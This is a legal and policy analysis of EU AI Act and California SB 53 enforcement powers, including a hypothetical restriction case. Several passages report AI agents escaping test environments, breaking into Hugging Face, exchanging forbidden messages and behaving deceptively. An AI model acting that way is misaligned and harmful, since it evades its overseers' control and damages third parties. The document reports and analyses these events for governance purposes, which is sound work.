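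The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes asks the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. The case for an evaluation is stronger than for going straight to the heavier measures, because an evaluation would produce evidence without taking a product away from anyone and could show whether a penalty or restriction was justified.

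Waiting also risks losing evidence, which a slower DSA case wouldn't necessarily do. Developers change their models and test environments quickly, so a regulator that arrives months later may be unable to reproduce what went wrong. The lack of a power to order developers to keep records about their models is therefore a real weakness. Such an order would be a small burden on a developer and would preserve the evidence while the Office worked through the legal questions.

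## Requiring mitigations, restricting a model and fining its provider in the EU

The Commission can gather evidence about a model through information requests and evaluations. To make the model safer, it can use Article 93 to require the provider to make changes, limit who can use the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the provider under Article 101.

### Three kinds of measure

As currently worded, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so these requests are effectively binding.

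| Point of Article 93(1) | What the Commission can request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for every provider, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't use point (a) to make a provider report a serious incident or protect its model's weights properly. It can instead fine the provider, restrict the model, or evaluate the model and then request mitigations.

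None of these options suits a late incident report well. Testing a model wouldn't show that a report was missing, and taking the model off the market over a missed deadline would be excessive. The Commission would probably request information to establish the facts and consider a fine for the delay. The gap is therefore manageable, but it is odd that the Act's simplest corrective power does not cover its most important safety duties.

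### The evidence for taking a model off the market

On the wording of Article 93 alone, the Commission needs less evidence to request a model's withdrawal, the heaviest measure, than to request a new safeguard, the middle one. It must evaluate the model before requesting a safeguard, but not before requesting withdrawal.

The Digital Services Act is much stricter than the AI Act about cutting off a service. Under its Article 82, which *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts* reproduces, the Commission must first have exhausted every other way to end an infringement, and the infringement must persist and cause serious harm that other means can't sufficiently address. Even then, the Commission has to turn to a national regulator. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in WSGR Data Advisor, describes restriction, withdrawal and recall under the AI Act as powers for "serious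 cases". That is a sensible prediction of how the powers will be used, but Article 93 doesn't limit them to serious cases.

There are good reasons not to require an evaluation before a restriction under point (c). A provider can prevent the evaluation that point (b) requires by refusing access to its model. If point (c) also required one, the provider could block every measure against a dangerous model and risk only a fine. Convincing evidence can also come from elsewhere, such as the provider's own incident report or an attack in progress. Neither reason explains why point (c) doesn't mention a risk or breach.

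The principle of proportionality, which applies to all EU action, fills most of this gap. A measure must be suitable for its aim, there must be no lighter measure that would work equally well, and the burden must not be excessive. To withdraw a model, the Commission would have to explain why a new safeguard or a narrower restriction wasn't enough. In most cases it would struggle to do that without an evaluation, or at least a good reason for not having one.

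The provider also has a right to be heard. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 94*, gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of an EU regulation on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The Commission must:

- state the exact grounds for a measure
- tell the provider how it can challenge the measure, and by when
- give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before adopting it

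The Commission can act before hearing the provider if the measure is too urgent to wait, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The Commission would therefore probably need more evidence to defend a withdrawal in court than to defend a mitigation. However, proportionality and the right to be heard do not let a provider predict how much more. EU courts also tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on the evidence it would normally want before restricting a model.

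### Restricting a hosted model

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the Act doesn't define either term for models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks the 2026 amendments, shows that they changed neither definition.

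These terms come from product law and suit goods that a manufacturer ships to shops. The most capable commercial models are mostly hosted, which means that the provider runs them on its own servers and customers use them over the internet. By analogy with the definitions for systems, the three measures could work as follows:

- **Restriction:** the provider limits who can use the model in the EU or what it can do there, for instance by switching off its access to tools.
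- **Withdrawal:** the provider stops offering the model to new customers, including companies that want to build it into their products.
- **Recall:** the provider also cuts off existing customers.

A provider can disable a hosted model within hours and restore it just as quickly, so a recall is easier to carry out and reverse than it is for most products. It could still place a heavy burden on others, because every service built on the model would have to switch to another model or stop working. If the provider has published the model's weights, a recall would achieve much less, since users can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

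A decision would also have to define the model carefully. Versions from the same pre-training run count as one model, so an order against "the model" could remove a whole family of products when only one version is dangerous.

Restricting a model also does little about risks inside the company. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it couldn't be withdrawn because it wasn't on the market. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have affected OpenAI's customers but wouldn't have stopped the company's tests. Better isolation of the test environments would have been more useful. In October, Virkkunen said the Commission's security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin reports.

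But isolation is a mitigation, so the Commission can't request it under point (b) until it has evaluated the model. OpenAI's account already describes how its agents got out, so waiting for an evaluation would delay a fairly light measure and might not make the decision much better informed.

### Commitments

A provider can avoid some of these difficulties by proposing its own solution. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate that risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, without having evaluated the model or found a breach.

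Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which the Commission tells a company its preliminary concerns and the company offers to change its behaviour. The Commission usually asks competitors and customers whether the offer would work, and may then make it binding. The company avoids a fine and a formal finding that it broke the law, while the Commission gets a remedy sooner and is less likely to end up in court.

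Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to consult anyone about a provider's offer or to publish the commitments it accepts, although the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments require the AI Office to publish those it accepts for AI systems. AI developers know far more than officials about which safeguards work, so outside experts could help to identify an offer that sounds better than it is. The Commission could ask its scientific panel for this help.

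Commitments can also settle part of a case. The Commission opened proceedings against the online marketplace AliExpress under the Digital Services Act in March 2024. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission later accepted commitments while continuing to pursue the company over illegal products. In an AI case, a provider might commit to isolating its tests while the Commission considered whether the provider had reported an incident late.

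This could work well for the incidents of summer 2026. Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has any power over internal tests, but the question doesn't need to be settled if a provider volunteers to improve them. The law would remain just as unclear for the next developer, though. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

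The Digital Omnibus expressly allows a fine if a provider breaks its commitments about an AI system, but the rules for models are less clear. Article 101 allows a fine if a model provider fails to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but the provider offers commitments rather than being asked for them. The European Commission apparently treats commitments as requested measures, because the implementing regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. The Commission can also reopen the case if a provider breaks its commitments.

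### Interim measures

Even 10 working days may be too long if people are already using a model to attack hospitals. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first look.

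Under the second condition, the Commission can't use interim measures against a provider that has met all its duties, even if its model turns out to be dangerous and the risk is urgent. It would instead have to restrict the model under Article 93(1)(c) and rely on the urgency exception to the right to be heard.

#### Whether a procedural regulation can create this power

The AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. The power to impose them appears only in a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted.

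LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that a delegated act can amend a law or add non-essential elements to it, while an implementing act ensures that the law is applied uniformly. Under the Court of Justice's case law, an implementing act can't supplement the law it implements. The regulation is an implementing act based on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which concerns evaluations, and Article 101(6), which allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining cases. A ban on a product after a first look is difficult to describe as a detail of how to impose a fine.

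The best reply is that the Act already contains the substance of the power. Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission restrict a model without an evaluation, and Article 94 lets it do so before a hearing if the matter is urgent. On this reading, Article 5(3) only describes an urgent use of existing powers, and it adds a protection for providers by requiring a likely infringement. Competition law also provides a precedent in *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force didn't mention them.

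This argument is probably good enough for an order that restricts a model. It is weaker for other orders, such as one telling a provider to change how it runs its tests, because Article 93(1)(b) allows mitigations only after an evaluation. The Commission would be wise to cite Article 93(1)(c) in any interim order so that it doesn't depend on the implementing regulation alone.

The Commission's draft of March 2026 already contained this power, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes. The public had four weeks to comment on the draft, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and a committee of member-state representatives gave its opinion before the Commission adopted the final text. None of this would cure a missing legal basis, but it makes it harder for companies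 to say that the power surprised them.

#### Comparison with other EU laws

The EU's laws on digital platforms also provide for interim measures. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the DSA's rule, and Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* reproduces the rule in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates how the largest platforms treat businesses and users. All three rules require a prima facie infringement but differ in other respects.

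| | AI models: implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | DSA, Article 70 | DMA, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the power | The Commission | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council |
| When it applies | Before proceedings open | During proceedings | During proceedings |
| Harm at risk | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | Serious damage to users of the service | Serious and irreparable damage to business or end users |
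| Duration | Not stated | Fixed period, renewable | Fixed period, renewable |

Under the DSA's *Recital 142*, interim measures should prevent developments that would be hard to reverse through a final decision. Some AI risks fit this description better than most platform cases do, because a company can't take back model weights once it has published them. Acting before proceedings open also saves time in urgent cases.

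But Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings", so if an urgent danger emerges a week after the Commission opens a case, it must use Article 93 instead. That is an odd result, but a more serious weakness is that an order under Article 5(3) has no time limit, whereas an order under the DSA expires unless the Commission renews it. Article 94 guarantees a prompt review only if the provider wasn't heard beforehand.

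The Commission has rarely used interim measures even in competition law, where it has been able to order them for decades. In October 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp policy to make Meta AI the only AI assistant on the service. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the Commission opened an investigation in December and ordered interim measures on 9 June 2026. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* adds that Meta had readmitted rival assistants in March for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the original ban. The order requires Meta to admit them free of charge until the final decision.

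That urgent order took about six months. An order against an AI provider could be quicker, because in Meta's case the Commission had to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm and sent the company two sets of written objections. Many developers release a new model within six months, so an order would need to be quicker.

A provider can challenge any of these measures in the EU courts, but must comply in the meantime. According to an EU court order on BAILII, a database of judgments, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless a judge exceptionally grants a suspension. To get one, the provider must show urgency and a prima facie case. Even a legally doubtful interim order therefore takes effect for a while, and a provider that later won could not recover the customers it had lost.

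### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the four things listed in the European Commission's *Article 101*:

1. breaches the Act's rules for general-purpose models
2. fails to answer an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
3. fails to comply with a measure under Article 93
4. refuses access to a model for an evaluation

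The maximum fine for any of the four breaches is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph's May 2026 article for Lawfare wrongly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to answer an information request or refusing access to a model. Those figures come from Article 99(5), as the list of fines in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* indicates, and apply to misleading information about AI systems. A company would face a maximum fine of 1% of turnover for misleading the AI Office about its chatbot, but 3% for misleading it about the model inside the chatbot.

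If the maximum fine for a refusal were only a third of the maximum for the breach it concealed, a provider with something to hide would have good reason to refuse. Making the two maximums equal removes much of that incentive, but not all, because the Commission still has to prove a breach it can't see.

#### The size of a fine

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. Above that turnover, the 3% limit sets the maximum fine.

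| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million for refusing to answer questions, compared with €200 million if the Lawfare figure were right. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

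The rule is harsher for small providers. For most breaches involving AI systems, smaller companies face whichever limit is lower, but Article 101 contains no such exception. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider has made under Article 93(3) or a code of practice. A fine of 15% of turnover is therefore unlikely except for a very serious breach.

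Article 101 doesn't clearly allow daily penalties, a common way to deal with a company that keeps refusing to comply. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but never gives the Commission the power to impose one. This looks like a drafting error. A provider that withholds information about its model therefore faces a large single fine, but no added penalty for each further day of delay. The Digital Omnibus does grant this power for AI systems, allowing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, which would take about 219 days to reach €600 million.

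#### The procedure

A fining case starts when the Commission opens proceedings. If it then concludes that the provider has probably committed a breach, it sends its preliminary findings.

The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft regulation. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, apart from annexes that contain evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline.

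The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted, but may not share it with the provider. This protects competitors' secrets, and perhaps those of researchers who supplied evidence, but the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the evidence against it. Neither the provider nor the outside specialists can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the scientific panel.

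Finally, the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, for which the law sets no deadline. In the DSA case against X, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) came two years after proceedings opened. At that pace, a case opened against an AI provider in December 2026 would end around December 2028. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

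The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Information requests, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the five years, but the total can't exceed ten, not counting time in court. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the first deadline would be 1 March 2032. An information request on 1 March 2030 would extend it to 1 March 2035, and further requests could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

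These generous limits don't help the Commission punish conduct that ended before it could impose fines, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, because EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for something that continued into August, such as a failure to assess the risks of its tests, or for a later breach, such as a misleading answer to the October questions. Measures under Article 93 don't have this problem, since they concern future risk.

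### An invented case from alert to restriction

Suppose a company called Halvard, with a turnover of €20 billion, offers a hosted model with systemic risk in the EU. Outside researchers find that ordinary customers can use the model to break into hospital networks, and they send their results to the scientific panel.

| Day | Step | Evidence the Commission or panel needs | Evidence in this case |
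|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel sends a qualified alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | The researchers have repeated the attack on copies of three hospital networks |
| 7 | The Commission requests information (Article 91) | A need for information to assess compliance | The alert leaves open what Halvard knew and which safeguards it uses |
| 28 | The AI Office consults the AI Board and starts an evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Halvard's reply on day 21 leaves out its own hacking tests |
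| 64 | The Commission announces planned mitigations and invites comments (Article 94) | Serious and substantiated concern from the evaluation | The model breaks into 14 of 20 test networks despite its safeguards |
| 78 | The Commission requests the mitigations (Article 93(1)(b)) | A concern that survives the provider's comments | Halvard shows that two of the networks were unrealistic, which leaves 12 successful attacks |
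| 99 | The Commission announces a planned restriction and invites comments (Article 94) | Reasons why a lighter measure isn't enough | Halvard added a filter by day 92, but evaluators got around it within a week |
| 113 | The Commission restricts the model (Article 93(1)(c)) | A restriction that is necessary and appropriate | Halvard has proposed nothing else that works |

The restriction bars EU customers from connecting the model to hacking tools or to other companies' networks unless Halvard has vetted them. A full withdrawal would be hard to justify, because the evaluators found no comparable risk when people used the model only to write text.

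The whole process takes 113 days. The two hearings account for 28 of them, and the other 85 depend on how quickly the Commission and Halvard work. Some steps could overlap. For example, the AI Office could hold a structured dialogue during the evaluation and accept a good commitment well before day 64.

Suppose Halvard's reply on day 21 reveals that criminals have used the model to shut down a hospital, and that Halvard never reported the attack. The Commission then faces an urgent risk to health and a likely breach of Article 55, so it could order interim measures within days. If Halvard had reported the attack on time and complied with all its other duties, the danger would be the same, but the Commission couldn't order interim measures. It would need to use Article 93(1)(c) instead and hear Halvard afterwards.

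The Commission would decide on any fine separately, possibly long after the restriction had ended. Halvard could owe up to €600 million for its incomplete reply even if the model turned out to be safe.

### The first decisions and American trade pressure

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no required mitigations, restrictions, binding commitments, interim measures or fines for any provider of a general-purpose model. Stanciuc reports that its inquiries into the summer's incidents had gone no further than information requests. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine, but opening them wouldn't by itself require OpenAI or Anthropic to change anything.

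Any strong measure would probably affect an American company, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European rules for such companies. Binkley (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, quotes his August 2025 claim that digital taxes and regulation "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". On 26 June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on goods from any country that taxes American companies' digital services, regardless of existing trade deals. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, the EU had ratified a deal with the US a day earlier. The deal caps tariffs on most EU exports at 15%.

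Trump next threatened the EU with new tariffs over a fine on Google. Campbell's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (2026) reports that the Commission had found Google's search rankings and anti-steering rules, which limit how app developers can direct customers to offers elsewhere, in breach of the Digital Markets Act. The South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) notes that he made the threat just after deciding to impose duties of at least 10% on goods from around 60 countries. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* links the dispute to the AI Act, whose enforcement powers took effect about a week later.

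None of these threats was about the AI Act, and the Commission fined Google less than a month after the June threat, which is some evidence that it will act under pressure. But the Google case was already well advanced, while the first AI case would be a new decision based on untested powers. Retaliation would also fall mostly on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would probably complain to the Commission. However, WSGR Data Advisor notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

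Trade pressure may affect which measure the Commission chooses more than whether it acts. A fine of several hundred million euros or a ban on a popular American model could easily provoke retaliation. A binding commitment to isolate tests or improve monitoring costs the provider much less and lets both sides describe the result as cooperation. In the cases of summer 2026, it could also reduce the risk more directly than a fine. However, the Commission might accept weak commitments to avoid a dispute, and without a duty to publish them, outsiders might not find out.

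## Enforcing SB 53 in California

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's own safety promises enforceable. The company must write and publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and can owe a penalty if it doesn't. The law gives nobody the power to order a mitigation, test a model or restrict its use, so no California agency could have done under SB 53 what the Commission did in Halvard's case.

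### The frontier AI framework

The text that the California Legislature passed lists ten subjects that the framework must address, and several of them concern escalation. The developer must describe how it:

- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies mitigations based on those assessments
- reviews the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
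- uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum for the approach itself. A company could promise to stop training when a model reaches a threshold, or only to hold a meeting. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. But no agency can send back a framework that is too vague. The Attorney General could only argue in court that it doesn't comply.

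In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, announcing that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities and that the work would not resume until stronger security controls were ready (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 gave no state official the power to order this pause or decide when it should end.

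A developer can also rewrite its thresholds. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose Halvard's framework bars the release of any model that can break into a well-defended network, and Halvard finds that its new model can. Halvard could drop the rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the published version was still binding on 2 March, but the law doesn't settle which version applies between the change and its publication.

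Halvard would find it hard to hide the change, because it would have to publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments by the day of the release. But SB 53 sets no standard for justifying the change, so "our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough.

The reasons do have to be honest. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large one also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. Halvard therefore couldn't justify the release by claiming that the model had passed a test it had failed.

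SB 53 is still an improvement on the purely voluntary frameworks that the major developers published before the law. A company that wants to abandon one of its safety rules now has to do so in public, and employees, customers and investors can object. But a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### The penalty

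A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- makes a prohibited false statement
- fails to follow its own framework

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only by suing. The penalty clause doesn't mention intent or negligence, so a developer may be liable for an accidental breach of its framework. Under the AI Act, the Commission must establish intent or negligence before it fines a provider.

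SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaches its lighter duties owes none. To act against it, the Attorney General would have to use other state laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The table compares the maximum penalty with 3% of revenue, the EU's limit for companies of this size.

| Annual revenue | Maximum for one violation | Share of revenue | Violations needed to reach 3% |
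|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 15 |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | 150 |
| $20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | 600 |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, about every 26 minutes. If following its framework would delay a profitable release by a week, paying that penalty would be much cheaper. A court could find more than one violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If Halvard used a model in breach of its framework for 90 days, this might be one violation or 90. The maximum penalty for 90 violations, $90 million, would be 0.45% of its annual revenue.

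The other consequences of a lawsuit probably deter large companies more than the civil penalty does. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents and use them in open court, and a ruling that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would worry its customers and investors.

However, the penalty clause doesn't provide for court orders to stop a violation. A developer could pay the penalty and continue the violation, and the Attorney General's only response under SB 53 would be to sue again. Cities and counties can't fill this gap, because the law overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

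### Evidence from employees

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework, so employees may be the state's best source of evidence. SB 53 added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

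The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Cal OES receives the companies' incident reports but is not on this list, though the Attorney General may pass a whistleblower's report on to it.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but perhaps not an engineer who happens to notice something odd during a training run. An older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. They have less protection if they report a danger that involves no violation, which could easily happen because the company writes the rules itself.

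These provisions are broader than the rest of SB 53 in that they cover dangers from any foundation model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update the employee every month on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any the employee has accused, must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the concerns.

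An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a considerably higher standard and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal.

In late May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages where they weren't supposed to. A covered employee who considered this a serious enough danger could have reported it to the Attorney General about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the employee would have needed to connect the forbidden messages to a risk of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and few people would have done so at the time.

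### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards to keep it from acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, and the group said the framework required these safeguards for models in that category.

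OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

This reply may well describe what OpenAI intended, but the public and the Attorney General can rely only on the published words. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after a release, its framework doesn't bind it very much. Only a court could decide whose reading is right, and the Attorney General hasn't publicly brought a case over the release. An agency that had to approve frameworks could have asked OpenAI to clarify the sentence in advance. Under SB 53, the simplest remedy is for OpenAI to rewrite the sentence, which would let OpenAI choose what it means for future models.

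### The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's strongest action so far relies mainly on much older laws. After the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state can therefore compel a developer to provide information, but Cal OES cannot do so under SB 53.

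In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. If it did stonewall them, the subpoena was less effective than it might seem.

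The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal bases, neither of which is SB 53:

- **Unfair competition (Business and Professions Code, section 17200).** This law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Public nuisance (Civil Code, section 3494).** A public authority can ask a court to end, or "abate", something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public at large.

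These laws avoid two weaknesses of SB 53. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that the breach was a critical safety incident, which Cal OES has already said it was not. A court can also issue an injunction, which could require OpenAI to isolate its tests or monitor its agents. The Commission can request the same kind of mitigation under Article 93.

According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed their protections for experiments, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

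That last allegation resembles SB 53's ban on false statements, but the unfair competition law is easier to use because the statement doesn't have to concern catastrophic risk. A violation of SB 53 could still become part of the case, since breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

OpenAI has some reasonable defences. Hugging Face is a private company, so the state will have to show that the tests endangered the public at large. If OpenAI has fixed its test environments, it could also argue that there is no continuing nuisance to abate. Some of the facts are also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published timeline, one of its own security alerts led it to the agents.

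The case may take years, and any order would come long after the models involved were obsolete. A judge would also have to decide which safeguards an AI laboratory needs, without the technical staff or scientific panel that advise the Commission. Litigation is an awkward way to regulate a developer, but it is currently the only way California can force one to change how it tests its models.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

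California nearly adopted stronger rules in 2024. SB 1047 would have required frontier companies to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he called for regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science" and objected to strict standards for even the most basic functions of AI systems.

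Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach because it contained several ways for the state to act. The bill's final text supports him on reporting. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been killed or injured, and it defined such incidents to include a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested.

The main counterargument is that the same definition in SB 1047 required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have disputed that the breach did so, much as it can dispute the similar condition in SB 53. But this would have been the only condition in dispute, whereas SB 53's deception category also requires deceptive techniques and excludes some evaluations. The breach would therefore probably have been reportable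 under SB 1047.

It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and duties to prevent such losses of control. A good auditor might have noticed that the test environment was easy to escape. But the audits were to begin only in 2026, so the first one might not have been finished by July. A shutdown switch wouldn't have helped until somebody knew to use it, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only about a week after the break-in.

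Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated as threats changed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto of SB 1047 set state AI policy back roughly two years. That estimate is easier to defend than a claim about prevention, because California is now considering audits and shutdown rules that it could already have had.

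### Proposals for stronger powers

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking into other systems or reading private data. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements at every stage of development.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it wanted fewer state rules, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delays to its research. Kimura accepts that the rules could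 favour OpenAI and still be necessary.

How much monitoring requirements would favour OpenAI depends on which companies they cover. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so adding monitoring to those duties would affect OpenAI's largest rivals and hardly any start-ups. OpenAI's advantage would be a more serious problem if the state extended the requirements to all developers.

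Newsom responded to the summer's incidents on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult Cal OES and national experts and recommend changes to state law.

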